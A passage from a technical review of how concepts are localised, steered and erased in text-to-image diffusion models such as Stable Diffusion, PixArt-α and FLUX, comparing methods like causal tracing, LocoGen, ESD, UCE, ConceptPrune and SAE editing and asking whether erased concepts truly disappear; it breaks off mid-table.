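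Spreading can't fully explain the difference. All three SAEs read the same block of the same model, so the objects spread equally far in each case, yet including the neighbours hardly helped G-SAE. SAeUron's features respond to parts such as ears and paws and probably leave much of the animal unmarked. Unless G-SAE marks a larger area, much of SAeUron's gain comes from covering patches its features missed.

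When Cywiński and Deja switched off block up.1.1, the objects were still visible, so the 94% success rate does not show that the model stores objects there. Switching off a block removes only what that block adds, whereas replacing its output at a patch also discards what earlier layers had put there. The replacement also gives the model something else to draw, such as grass, at each timestep.

The SDXL Turbo results show that an edit at the wrong block can achieve little. After patch replacement, the classifier still recognised the object meant to be erased in about 86% of pictures, almost as often as it recognised the objects meant to be kept. The artefact rate of 8% shows that the edit did change some pictures, so poor detection may not fully explain this. Surkov and colleagues had found that this block mainly adds colour and texture, so the object's shape is probably settled before the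 activations reach it.

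## Can a concept be traced to particular layers or weights?

Before erasing a concept with an SAE, researchers have to choose which block to edit. They usually switch off blocks one at a time and check what disappears from the images, but this can miss a concept that several blocks supply. In causal tracing, researchers instead damage the concept in the prompt, then look for a layer that can restore it.

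### Restoring one layer at a time

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied causal tracing, a method from language model research, to Stable Diffusion. The method takes three runs for a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh".

1. In the clean run, the model receives the prompt and the team saves every layer's activations.
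2. In the corrupted run, the team adds random noise to the word vectors for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
3. In the restored run, the team repeats the corrupted run but replaces one layer's output with the saved one at every timestep. If the style returns, they call that layer causal.

They repeated the third run for each of 70 layers in the U-Net and scored each picture by its CLIP similarity to the original caption. To decide what score meant that an attribute had returned, they asked people which restored pictures matched the caption, using ten prompts for each kind of attribute. The main test used 168 captions about objects, 560 about styles and 560 about colours, plus some about animals performing actions.

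The causal layers were spread over the whole U-Net, most densely in the decoder, and were mainly self-attention layers and convolution blocks. They differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, a colour or an action, while the cross-attention layer in the middle stage could restore only actions. Most cross-attention layers could restore nothing, which is surprising because the prompt enters the U-Net through them.

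A causal layer may not be the one that produces the concept. Its saved output contains whatever earlier layers computed in the clean run, so restoring that output could bring back Van Gogh's style even if the layer's own weights contributed nothing to the style. The corrupted run also receives this information from the clean run again at every timestep. When the team added noise to the entire encoded prompt, restoring certain single layers still brought back something close to the original picture.

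Tracing therefore shows that a layer's activations are enough to bring a concept back, which is a form of steering, but not that the layer is necessary. If five layers can each restore a style alone, the model could probably lose any one of them and still produce that style.

In the text encoder, by contrast, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject, such as "Gogh", was causal for all four attributes. Basu and colleagues used this finding to build DiffQuickFix, an editing method that changes one matrix in that layer so that the erased phrase gives the output of a replacement phrase. An edit takes less than a second, about a thousandth of the time needed for fine-tuning. They also used the method to update facts. For prompts about the president of the United States, CLIP similarity to Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and similarity to Joe Biden rose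 from 0.22 to 0.29.

The same edit in any of the encoder's 11 other self-attention layers hardly changed the pictures, so tracing had correctly predicted where the edit would work. Edits in these layers may fail because the encoder reads from left to right and later positions copy information from the subject. After the first layer, an edit at the subject's last word would miss those copies.

### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

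Tracing was less useful in other models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found that only about 5% of the U-Net's layers were causal in Stable Diffusion XL, and that DeepFloyd had no strongly causal layers. Neither model had a single causal state in its text encoder. Stable Diffusion XL combines two CLIP encoders and DeepFloyd uses a T5 encoder, so the team suggests that the single state appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder alone.

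Their alternative, LocoGen, removes a concept from the prompt given to a few adjacent cross-attention layers, while the other layers receive the original prompt. For example, those few layers might receive "a painting" instead of "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears from the image, the team concludes that those layers control it. Testing only adjacent layers shortens the search, since 16 layers have 15 adjacent pairs but 120 possible pairs.

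| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style: first layer swapped | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | Varies | Varies | Varies |

The team swapped the prompt in two layers at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, two or three in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three to five in Stable Diffusion XL. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, another generator, and the fine-tuning evidently did not move the controlling layers. In DeepFloyd, LocoGen located the styles of individual painters but not style in general, because the layers depended on the prompt. Van Gogh's style responded to swaps starting at layer 12, and Monet's to swaps starting at layer 16.

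Five people then compared 132 pairs of pictures and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Each pair had one picture from the normal model and one made with the prompt swapped.

| Attribute | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90% | 38% | 14% |
| Objects | 92% | 62% | 39% |
| Facts | 100% | 87% | 59% |

The paper's headline success rate of 92.58% counts every rating above 1 as a success, so a picture that still looks mostly like a Van Gogh can qualify. The layers controlled facts well, but the evidence that they control styles is weaker than this rate suggests.

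Still, this is closer to a test of necessity than causal tracing is. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the style fades even though 14 of the 16 layers still receive the words "in the style of Van Gogh". This is compatible with the earlier study, in which few cross-attention layers could restore a concept. If the style has to enter through two layers together, restoring only one may not be enough.

LocoGen shows where the U-Net receives information about a style from the prompt, but the ability to generate that style could depend on any of the later layers.

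Basu and colleagues also rewrote the key and value matrices in the selected layers, a method they call LocoEdit. This removed styles, altered objects and updated facts in all the models except DeepFloyd. After the edits, DeepFloyd produced incoherent pictures, even though LocoGen had found layers that controlled its output. They attribute this to its text encoder, T5, in which every word can draw on every other, so the last word of the subject doesn't contain everything an edit would need to change.

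In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they also switched off individual numbers in the keys and values, choosing those that differed most between prompts with and without the artist's name. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 numbers removed the style in their examples. The pictures got worse as they switched off more, which they think is because those numbers also carry information about other attributes.

### Three places to change the weights

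Most methods that erase concepts by changing weights edit a preselected type of layer, without tracing the concept to particular layers first. The layer type differs among three well-known methods.

ESD, which Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), fine-tunes the model to steer away from a concept. For a prompt that names the concept, the new target for the noise estimate is

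$$\epsilon^{*}=\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

where both estimates on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model. This reverses classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the same difference. With $\eta=1$, the model learns to respond as if the prompt were empty. A larger $\eta$ pushes it past that point, much as a negative multiplier overshoots in SAE steering.

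ESD has two versions. One fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, so the change depends mostly on the words in the prompt, and its developers used it for artists' styles. The other fine-tunes the rest of the U-Net's layers and is meant for concepts such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention them. Cross-attention holds about 44 million of the U-Net's 860 million parameters, so the second version changes about 19 times as many parameters as the first.

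UCE (Unified Concept Editing), from an overlapping team, needs no fine-tuning. It edits the key and value matrices in cross-attention so that the words for an unwanted concept produce the keys and values of a replacement. Let the columns of $C_1$ be the encoded words to erase, those of $C_*$ their replacements, and those of $C_0$ the words to preserve. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, describe UCE as choosing the new matrix $W'$ that minimises

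$$\lVert W'C_1-WC_*\rVert^2+\lVert W'C_0-WC_0\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W'=W\,(C_*C_1^\top+C_0C_0^\top)\,(C_1C_1^\top+C_0C_0^\top)^{-1}$$

Suppose the encoder represents "Van Gogh" as (1, 0) and "painting" as (0, 1), and the edit should replace the former with the latter while preserving "painting". The formula becomes

$$W'=W\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

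Both phrases now produce $W(0,1)^\top$, as intended. But suppose "Gauguin" is (0.8, 0.6) and is not on the list of phrases to preserve. It now produces $W(0,1.4)^\top$, so the model treats it as a stronger version of "painting". An edit to a shared matrix affects every phrase that resembles the erased one, unless that phrase is on the list.

ConceptPrune, by Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), edits the feed-forward networks rather than cross-attention. These small networks follow the attention layers and process each position separately. The method scores individual weights in the second layer of each feed-forward network by how much their contribution changes when the prompt contains the concept, then sets the selected weights to zero.

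*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 200 prompts for each of six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). The first two columns describe the edit that removes parachutes.

| Method | Weights changed | Parameters changed | Parachutes not detected | Average for six concepts |
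|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0 | 23.5% | 14.2% |
| ESD | U-Net outside cross-attention | 816 million | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | 19 million | 70.5% | 68.7% |
| ConceptPrune | Feed-forward networks | 1 million | 93.5% | 88.2% |

ConceptPrune is the most striking case for localisation because it sets about a thousandth of the U-Net's parameters to zero and changes nothing else. It also has little effect on ordinary captions, lowering their average CLIP score from 25.75 to 25.56. But the zeroed weights are spread throughout the U-Net's depth, across 16 feed-forward networks, one in each transformer block.

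The pruned weights aren't specific to one concept either. When Li and colleagues used ConceptPrune to erase Van Gogh's style, a classifier failed to recognise the styles of five other artists in 39% of pictures, compared with 6% before the edit. Five everyday objects were almost unaffected. The pruned weights therefore seem to contribute to painting styles in general.

### Does the length of a weight vector matter?

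Sun and colleagues argue that editing methods should rotate weights without changing their lengths. They tested the idea by altering the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion in three ways and generating pictures of a cat.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply every weight by 0.5 | Still a cat, with hardly any visible difference |
| Rotate all the columns of a matrix together by a small amount | The subject clearly changes |
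| Rotate each column separately | The whole picture deteriorates |

Halving a vector's length moves it as far as rotating it by about 29°, so a small rotation affected the cat more than a larger change in length did. The team concludes that direction carries the concept, and that the angles between the columns matter for image quality in general. The team tested only one concept, and the evidence is a set of example pictures.

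It is also weak evidence of where the model represents cats. Every prompt passes through the same matrices, so a shared rotation alters the keys and values for dogs and houses too. The layers that use these keys and values were trained with them in their original orientation, so they would probably process any concept incorrectly after a rotation.

Sun and colleagues' Orthogonal Concept Erasure looks for a rotation that affects the target and little else. In its simplest form, it uses the same objective as UCE but requires $W'=PW$, where $P$ is a matrix that preserves all lengths and angles. The full method rotates the subspace that the erased concepts span together, instead of matching each concept to its own replacement.

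The advantage was largest when the team erased many concepts. After they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a face detector still recognised them in 3% of pictures with their method and 59% with UCE. It recognised celebrities meant to remain in 94% and 77% respectively. With the simpler objective, the figures were 8% and 91%, so grouping the concepts explains only a small part of the difference. A rotation can be reversed exactly, so this edit deletes no information from the matrices but changes which keys and values the celebrity's name produces.

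*CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) also tries to remove only the essential part of a concept, but its "components" are parts of the concept's effect on the noise estimate, not parts of the network. The method starts with the difference between the model's noise estimates for the concept's prompt and for an empty prompt. It trains a small network to divide this difference into four parts, according to whether each part changes with the noisy image, the wording of the prompt, both or neither.

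Training swaps parts between examples. If a part should be independent of the noise, swapping it between two examples with different noise should leave both reconstructions unchanged. The method then fine-tunes the cross-attention weights to change the part that depends on the wording but not on the noise, while keeping the other three the same.

On ten object classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.4% of pictures, down from 90.5%, and the other objects in 87.8%. UCE erased objects more thoroughly, reducing recognition to 1.9%, but the classifier recognised the other objects in only 76.8% of pictures. All the methods in this comparison could change only attention weights, so the differences come mainly from how each method changed them.

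The choice of component mattered less for erasure than the method's design implies. When Zhao and colleagues targeted each of the four components, all four versions removed much of the concept, although one removed less of it. The main advantage of the component they chose was that altering it did less damage to other pictures.

### Choosing weights with a method from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find brain regions involved in a task by looking for places where activity differs between performing the task and resting. Li and colleagues' erasure method, CeFlune, applies this idea to diffusion models, with a prompt such as "parachute" as the task and an empty prompt as rest. The smallest unit CeFlune selects is a whole weight matrix, of which Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 264.

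For each matrix, the method subtracts the input's score from the output's score. The score is the sum of the activation's absolute values divided by its Euclidean length, multiplied by the share of values that are not practically zero. The activations (3, 4), (6, 8) and (4, 3) all score 1.4, because the score measures how evenly activity is spread, regardless of its overall strength or which values are large. If a concept changed only the direction of an activation, the score could stay the same.

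The team tracks the score throughout generation and averages it over 60 random starts. They select a matrix if its curve for the concept has no statistically significant rank correlation with its curve for the empty prompt. With 50 timesteps, a correlation of 0.25 would not be significant, so some selected matrices may respond somewhat similarly to the two prompts.

For parachutes, this procedure chose six matrices with 11 million parameters. CeFlune then fine-tuned them with a target like ESD's and losses that protect the rest of the prediction and pull each matrix's response towards its resting level. Afterwards, the classifier found no parachutes in the 200 pictures. But the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 25.75 to 19.58, a much larger drop than for any of the other five concepts, so this is a poor example of a clean local edit. Across all six concepts, the erasure rate was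 96.8% and the CLIP score averaged 24.57.

The most useful experiment replaced the selected matrices with random ones and kept the same training.

| Version | Concept not detected | CLIP score, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.2% | 25.75 |
| Selected matrices | 96.8% | 24.57 |
| Same number of random matrices | 67.1% | 25.09 |
| Random matrices with about as many parameters | 74.5% | 25.16 |
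| Selected matrices, without one of the losses | 71.6% | 25.80 |
| Selected matrices set to zero | 87.5% | 21.47 |

The selection clearly helps, but randomly chosen matrices still achieve about two-thirds to three-quarters of the improvement over the original model, so most of the erasure doesn't require knowing where the concept is. Removing the training loss term that pushes the model's prediction away from the concept reduced erasure about as much as choosing the matrices at random. That term doesn't affect where the edit takes place.

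Setting the selected matrices to zero tests more directly whether the model needs them. This prevented the concept from appearing in most pictures, but the large fall in the CLIP score shows that the model also uses the matrices for other things. In a separate comparison of 40 concepts, some unrelated pairs shared most of their matrices, with an overlap of up to 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. The selection also depends on the number of random starts. Sets chosen from one start had an average overlap of 0.20 with the sets chosen from all 60, compared with 0.83 for sets chosen from 50 starts.

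### Does a successful edit show where a concept is stored?

Removing a concept by changing a layer does not prove that the concept was stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between where information is stored and editing in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

They used causal tracing to measure where the model stored each of 652 facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the subject reduced this to 0.001. A layer would score 0.5 if restoring its output raised the probability to 0.462, recovering half of the loss.

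The team then used the ROME method to change each fact to a false one, editing one layer at a time. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. If tracing identifies the right place to edit, a fact should be easier to change in a layer where its tracing score is high.

Tracing scores were poor predictors of whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing score and success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to only 94.8%. Average success scores were above 96% in every layer tested except the last.

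An edit can therefore work in a layer that doesn't store the original fact, possibly because the edited layer adds a signal strong enough to override what the other layers supply. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit does not show that the chosen component is necessary, that it is the best place to edit, or that edits elsewhere would have failed.

They did find that tracing scores were related to editing success when they designed the editing task to resemble tracing. In that one case, they added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing scores did.

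These results concern facts in a language model, and none of the studies covered here repeats the full comparison in a diffusion model. But the erasure results show the same problem. UCE and ConceptPrune change entirely different weights, and both make parachutes much rarer. If a successful edit showed where a concept is stored, parachutes would be stored in both the cross-attention matrices and the feed-forward networks. More likely, UCE stops the prompt from triggering a parachute, while ConceptPrune disrupts some of the processing needed to draw one.

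DiffQuickFix provides the strongest evidence for a special location, because the same edit failed in the text encoder's other layers. But its edit closely resembles the tracing experiment, since both change the output of the same layer at the same word, so their agreement may be another case like the one Hase and colleagues found. The location is also special only within the text encoder, because ESD can remove the same painters' styles by changing only the U-Net.

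## Where are concepts in diffusion transformers, which have no bottleneck?

A U-Net's bottleneck is both its middle and its narrowest part, so we can't tell from the h-space results which property made it a good place to edit. Diffusion transformers separate the two because all their blocks are the same size. If image models represent concepts such as smiles halfway through the network even without a bottleneck, a transformer's middle blocks should work like h-space. They should have no such advantage if the bottleneck worked because it compressed the image.

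### Inside a transformer block

A diffusion transformer cuts the noisy image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. The number of tokens and their length stay the same from the first block to the last. Each block computes an update $R_\ell$ and adds it to its input:

$$X^{\ell+1} = X^{\ell} + R_\ell(X^{\ell})$$

This running total, the residual stream, carries information past every block, much as skip connections carry it past the bottleneck.

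Diffusion transformers take in the prompt in different ways. PixArt-α and SANA, two text-to-image transformers, have cross-attention layers like a U-Net's. FLUX has no cross-attention layers and begins with 19 double-stream blocks, where text and image tokens have separate weights but share one attention calculation, so they influence each other. The 38 single-stream blocks that follow process both kinds of token together, as *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) describes. FLUX's text tokens therefore change from block to block, whereas all of a U-Net's cross-attention layers receive the same encoded prompt.

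FLUX also receives a summary of the prompt. Its T5 encoder supplies the individual words, while CLIP condenses the whole prompt into one "pooled" vector. The model combines this vector with the timestep to get a conditioning vector $c$, which rescales and shifts the activations in each block:

$$\text{AdaLN}(h\,|\,c) = \gamma(c)\odot\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}+\beta(c)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned functions, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.

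Many of these models use flow matching, which mixes picture and noise along a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,n$, and trains the network to predict $n-x_0$. Subtracting $t$ times this prediction from $x_t$ gives the predicted picture, so the editing methods work on these models with little change.

### The search for a replacement for h-space

In *Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for an editing space in U-ViT, a transformer that keeps the U-Net's long skip connections but not its narrow middle. This makes U-ViT a fairly good test of whether the narrow middle matters.

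Hu and colleagues first tried editing the middle layer. The edits often made changes unrelated to the original picture or produced poor images, which the team attributes to the lack of spatial compression. A face U-Net's bottleneck is smaller than the image, but U-ViT's middle layer has 257 tokens of 1,024 numbers each, about 64 times as many numbers as the compressed image that enters the network. The team also found that this was too many numbers to calculate a stable direction, so a smile direction may exist there that they had too few examples to estimate reliably.

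Edits worked best at the start of the network, before it cuts the image into patches. The team named this u-space, by analogy with h-space. But u-space has the same 4 by 32 by 32 shape as the compressed noisy image, so editing it amounts to editing $x_t$, which is closer to what Park and colleagues did than to editing a bottleneck.

For each attribute, the team computed the average difference, at each timestep, between inverted photographs with and without it. Adding the directions for "smile", "young" and "male" one after another produced all three changes in one face. With 100 sampling steps, editing only the first 5 or 10 had too weak an effect, editing the first 30 to 50 worked consistently, and editing all 100 failed to preserve the person's identity. Editing every fifth step throughout generation mostly failed.

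Principal components gave Haas and colleagues usable directions in the bottleneck, but they did not work here. When computed from 10,000 samples, the same component changed different faces in different ways. Labelled directions also sometimes had unintended effects, and adding "male" to a picture of a man could give him a hat. All this evidence consists of example pictures. The numerical comparison with an earlier editing method tested changes to the weight of words in the prompt, not u-space.

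Yet a transformer's middle layers can be steered. Xu and colleagues added dense directions there, for example to make a table wooden, and compared them with their SAE features. The results table shows how much the object's similarity to the requested description increased, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Rewriting the prompt | Adding the dense direction |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 37.9 | 38.8 |
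| Nitro-1-PixArt | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| SANA | 39.3 | 34.8 |

Editing one middle layer produced most of the change that a new prompt would have made, even allowing for the choice of the best strength for each picture. With the best dictionary for each model, single SAE features, which are fixed vectors, achieved at least 78% of the dense direction's gain on all three models.

Hu and colleagues used vectors that covered the whole grid, with separate numbers for every patch. Xu and colleagues used an SAE feature's vector, which is only one token long and so has far fewer numbers to estimate, and added it to every token in the object. Their results seem to conflict, possibly because whole-image vectors fail without a bottleneck while single-token directions still work.

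### Directions in FLUX's attention outputs

Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, edit the outputs of the joint attention layers. To add eyeglasses, they run a layer on the same image tokens with three prompts: the original $c$, the edit prompt $e$ ("eyeglasses") and an empty prompt. Let $a(c)$, $a(e)$ and $a(\varnothing)$ be the outputs. The method removes the part of $a(e)$ that lies along $a(\varnothing)$ and adds a multiple of the rest:

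$$a' = a(e)-\frac{a(e)\cdot a(\varnothing)}{\lVert a(\varnothing)\rVert^2}\,a(\varnothing),\qquad \hat a = a(c)+\lambda\,a'$$

If $a(\varnothing)$ is (2, 0) and $a(e)$ is (2, 1), then $a'$ is (0, 1). The subtraction removes what the layer would add without a prompt. A mask can also limit the edit to positions that respond strongly to the word "eyeglasses".

Fifty people rated how well the edits showed the requested attribute while preserving the face. FluxSpace averaged 4.19 out of 5, and the best of four other methods averaged 3.34. FluxSpace also kept the pictures closest to the originals, but this may be partly because its edits were milder. Two of the other methods matched the edit text better, with CLIP scores of 0.37 and 0.36 for eyeglasses, compared with 0.32 for FluxSpace.

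The direction $a'$ differs for every image, prompt, timestep and layer, so these results don't show that eyeglasses correspond to one fixed vector. They also don't show where in the network the concept is represented, because Dalva and colleagues varied the strength, the mask and the starting step, but not which blocks they edited.

### Two routes for the prompt

FluxSpace can also change the pooled CLIP vector. With the attention edits switched off, moving this vector towards "comics style" turned a portrait into a comic, so a change outside the image tokens was enough to steer style. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) similarly reports that replacing only FLUX's CLIP encoder with an edited one cut nudity by nearly half, although T5 still supplied the individual words.

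Some evidence suggests that the conditioning vector is itself a kind of bottleneck. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that take a class label, such as "goldfish", instead of a prompt. In most of these models, only about 10 to 20 of the vector's 1,152 numbers were large. In one model, setting the 448 smallest to zero raised the Fréchet Inception Distance only from 7.17 to 7.21. Zeroing the 762 smallest raised it to 9.22, while zeroing the eight largest raised it to 524.

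The last figure is weak evidence that the large numbers identify goldfish. The vectors for different classes have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so their large numbers are mostly the same for every class, and removing them could ruin any picture. Better evidence is that 15 to 20 of the numbers account for most of the variation between classes, and that the classes remain well separated when only the large numbers are kept. Even so, the vector represents the request for a goldfish, as an encoded prompt does, rather than the developing picture.

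FLUX's text tokens can be steered too. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) averages the difference in text-token activations between prompts with and without a concept, then subtracts the resulting vectors during generation. It edits a block's output and not just its update, because in any residual network, correcting only the update leaves in place what earlier blocks added. Let $X^+$ and $R^+$ be a block's input and update for the prompt you want to imitate, and $X^-$ its input for the original prompt. Correcting only the update gives $X^-+R^+$, while the target is $X^++R^+$.

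On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the method reduced the exposed body parts found by a detector from 612 to 105. Vectors computed at the first step worked about as well as separate vectors for each step, and vectors from a fast version of FLUX also steered the slower one. One reason may be that the text tokens start from the same encoded prompt at every step, whereas the image tokens start from an increasingly clear picture.

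### A sparse autoencoder that is told the time

Image activations do change with the timestep, and *TIDE* adapts its SAE to this. Before encoding an activation $x$, it applies

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,\big(1+\text{scale}(t)\big)+\text{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes the scale and shift, starting from the weights that PixArt-α uses to adjust its activations to the timestep. The team trained one SAE for each of PixArt-α's 28 blocks.

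Giving the autoencoder the timestep improved its reconstructions a little. On new images, the average squared error fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations rose from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the tokens raised the similarity more, to 0.962, and adding the timestep then brought it to 0.964.

The team groups the features into three levels. Some respond to depth, such as "near", "far" and "shadow". Others respond to a class and its parts. For example, pictures of eagles activate features for birds, flying and beaks. The finest respond to a detail and its position, such as the beak itself. To find these features, the team chose concepts, collected 1,000 images of each and looked for the tokens with the most similar features, so this is evidence that the features detect concepts chosen in advance. The dictionary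 is also not very sparse. The usual setting allows about 3,700 of its 73,728 features (5%) to be active, compared with about 32 in SAeUron.

To edit images, the team changed features in the second-to-last block. In example pictures, this removed a Rococo style, made a person older, and changed the shape and orientation of buildings. The main quantitative result is on safety, where the success rate of unsafe prompts fell from 17.8% to 0.64%. But that test's baseline is Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net, so the result is little evidence about transformers.

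The team also measured how much image quality suffered when the SAE's reconstruction passed through different blocks.

| Block | Rise in Fréchet Inception Distance | Match with complex prompts (0.412 without the SAE) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.19 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.244 |
| 27 | 0.34 | 0.352 |
| 28 | 0.04 | 0.349 |

The team concludes that deeper layers carry richer meaning. A simpler explanation is that an error in block 4 passes through 24 more blocks, while an error in block 28 passes through none. The table shows where the model tolerates an imperfect copy, which may not be where it represents concepts.

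### How many blocks does a concept need?

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, rank blocks by how much the words for a concept add to the image tokens. For word $j$ and image token $i$, a block's score is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_h A^h_{i,j}\,v^h_j\,W^h_o \Big\rVert$$

where $h$ runs over the block's attention heads, $A$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the word's value vector and $W_o$ is the output matrix. Attention alone would be misleading. With one head, a word that receives 60% of the attention but has an output vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a word with 10% of the attention and a length of 2 contributes 0.2. The method averages these scores over image tokens, prompts and random starts.

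The team tests the ranking with a prompt swap like LocoGen's, giving the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert". The test covers 1,108 artists and 171 other concepts, including celebrities, landmarks and animals.

The pattern depended on the model and the kind of concept. A few of SANA's 10 blocks carried most concepts, whereas PixArt-α spread them more widely. In FLUX, changing the prompt in 2 of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but animals were much harder to remove.

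That FLUX result may overstate how local the characters are, because the text tokens pass from block to block. A neutral prompt inserted at one block also reaches later blocks, unless the implementation restores the original text. In PixArt-α, each cross-attention layer reads the prompt separately, so swapping the prompt affects only the chosen blocks.

The number of blocks needed also varied by artist. In PixArt-α, four of the 28 blocks were enough to remove the style of about 80% of artists, but Picasso usually needed six to eight and Van Gogh about 12. The 80% depends on the threshold for counting a style as removed. Abstract, simple styles seemed to need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones, although the team relied on GPT-4o to spot this pattern. With the six top-ranked blocks, the average similarity to the artist's style fell only from 0.848 to 0.778. The best run of six adjacent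 blocks, found by trying them all, lowered it to 0.767, so the ranking did nearly as well with about a twenty-eighth of the computation.

Zarei and colleagues then erased 30 artists' styles by fine-tuning only five blocks of PixArt-α, so that prompts naming one of the artists produced an ordinary painting. After 200 training steps, this method removed the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and better preserved other styles and general image quality. It also ran 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

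This is a practical reason to restrict the edit, but the comparison was with all 28 blocks, not five random ones. Li and colleagues' random matrices achieved most of the erasure in a U-Net, so five random blocks might do fairly well here too. In video transformers, *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) finds that the depth of the edit matters, but even at favourable depths, direct changes to activations often damage unrelated content.

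There is also less evidence on concept erasure in transformers than in U-Nets. Of the 22 earlier erasure methods that Li and colleagues list, only five had been tested on FLUX or adapted to it. *EraseAnything++* (2026) explains that methods built for cross-attention layers only partially remove concepts from FLUX, which has no such layers.

### Was it the meaning or the shape?

The evidence favours the explanation based on the network's shape. A face U-Net's bottleneck is small enough that a few aligned portraits can define a smile vector for the whole picture. A transformer's middle layer keeps every patch at full size, and its residual stream carries shape, colour and detail together. Xu and colleagues' wooden tables show that concepts can still be steered there, but the vectors apply to single tokens and need a mask to specify where they go.

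U-ViT also differs from the face U-Nets in its training objective and in using attention instead of convolutions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the bottleneck. A better test would be to train two transformers on the same portraits, one that narrows towards its middle and one with constant width, and add a smile vector halfway through each. The pixel-space study that added skip connections to two such designs measured only image quality, and none of the editing studies has made this comparison.

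## Is a concept gone after it has been erased?

For most of the erasure rates in the previous sections, researchers prompted the edited model for a concept and counted the pictures in which a classifier didn't find it. An edit passes this test if the model can no longer draw a church, but also if the model still can and the word "church" no longer makes it do so. Only the first outcome would show that the edit changed something the model needs to draw a church, so several teams have looked for erased concepts in other ways.

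### Steered away or unable to draw it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two ways an edit meant to erase a concept could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt guides generation, so a prompt for a church produces something else, although the model could still draw one. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of churches less likely whatever the prompt, possibly to the point where the model can't produce them at all.

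We can't tell which of these has happened from what the model draws for "church", because a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even for a string of random letters. The two possibilities would lead to different results in other situations.

| | If the edit steers the model away | If the model has lost the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Given other cues, such as an unfinished picture | The concept returns | The concept stays absent |
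| Pictures drawn instead | Varied, like those from an empty prompt | Mostly one similar concept |
| Other concepts | Little affected | Related ones suffer |

The team erased ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, including UCE and both versions of ESD. RECE repeats an edit like UCE's to catch inputs that still produce the concept, and STEREO searches for such inputs and then trains against them. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at generating the concept. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to get better at generating it, then applies the opposite change to the original weights.

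Searching for unusual inputs that bring back an erased concept worked well against UCE and ESD, but much less well against gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO.

Two other tests keep the original prompt. In the completion test, the unedited model denoises an image for 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finishes it. In the noise test, the team adds extra noise after each step, so that generation can depart from its usual path, and keeps the image that best matches the concept from several attempts. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, unrelated ones.

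| Method | Prompt only | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
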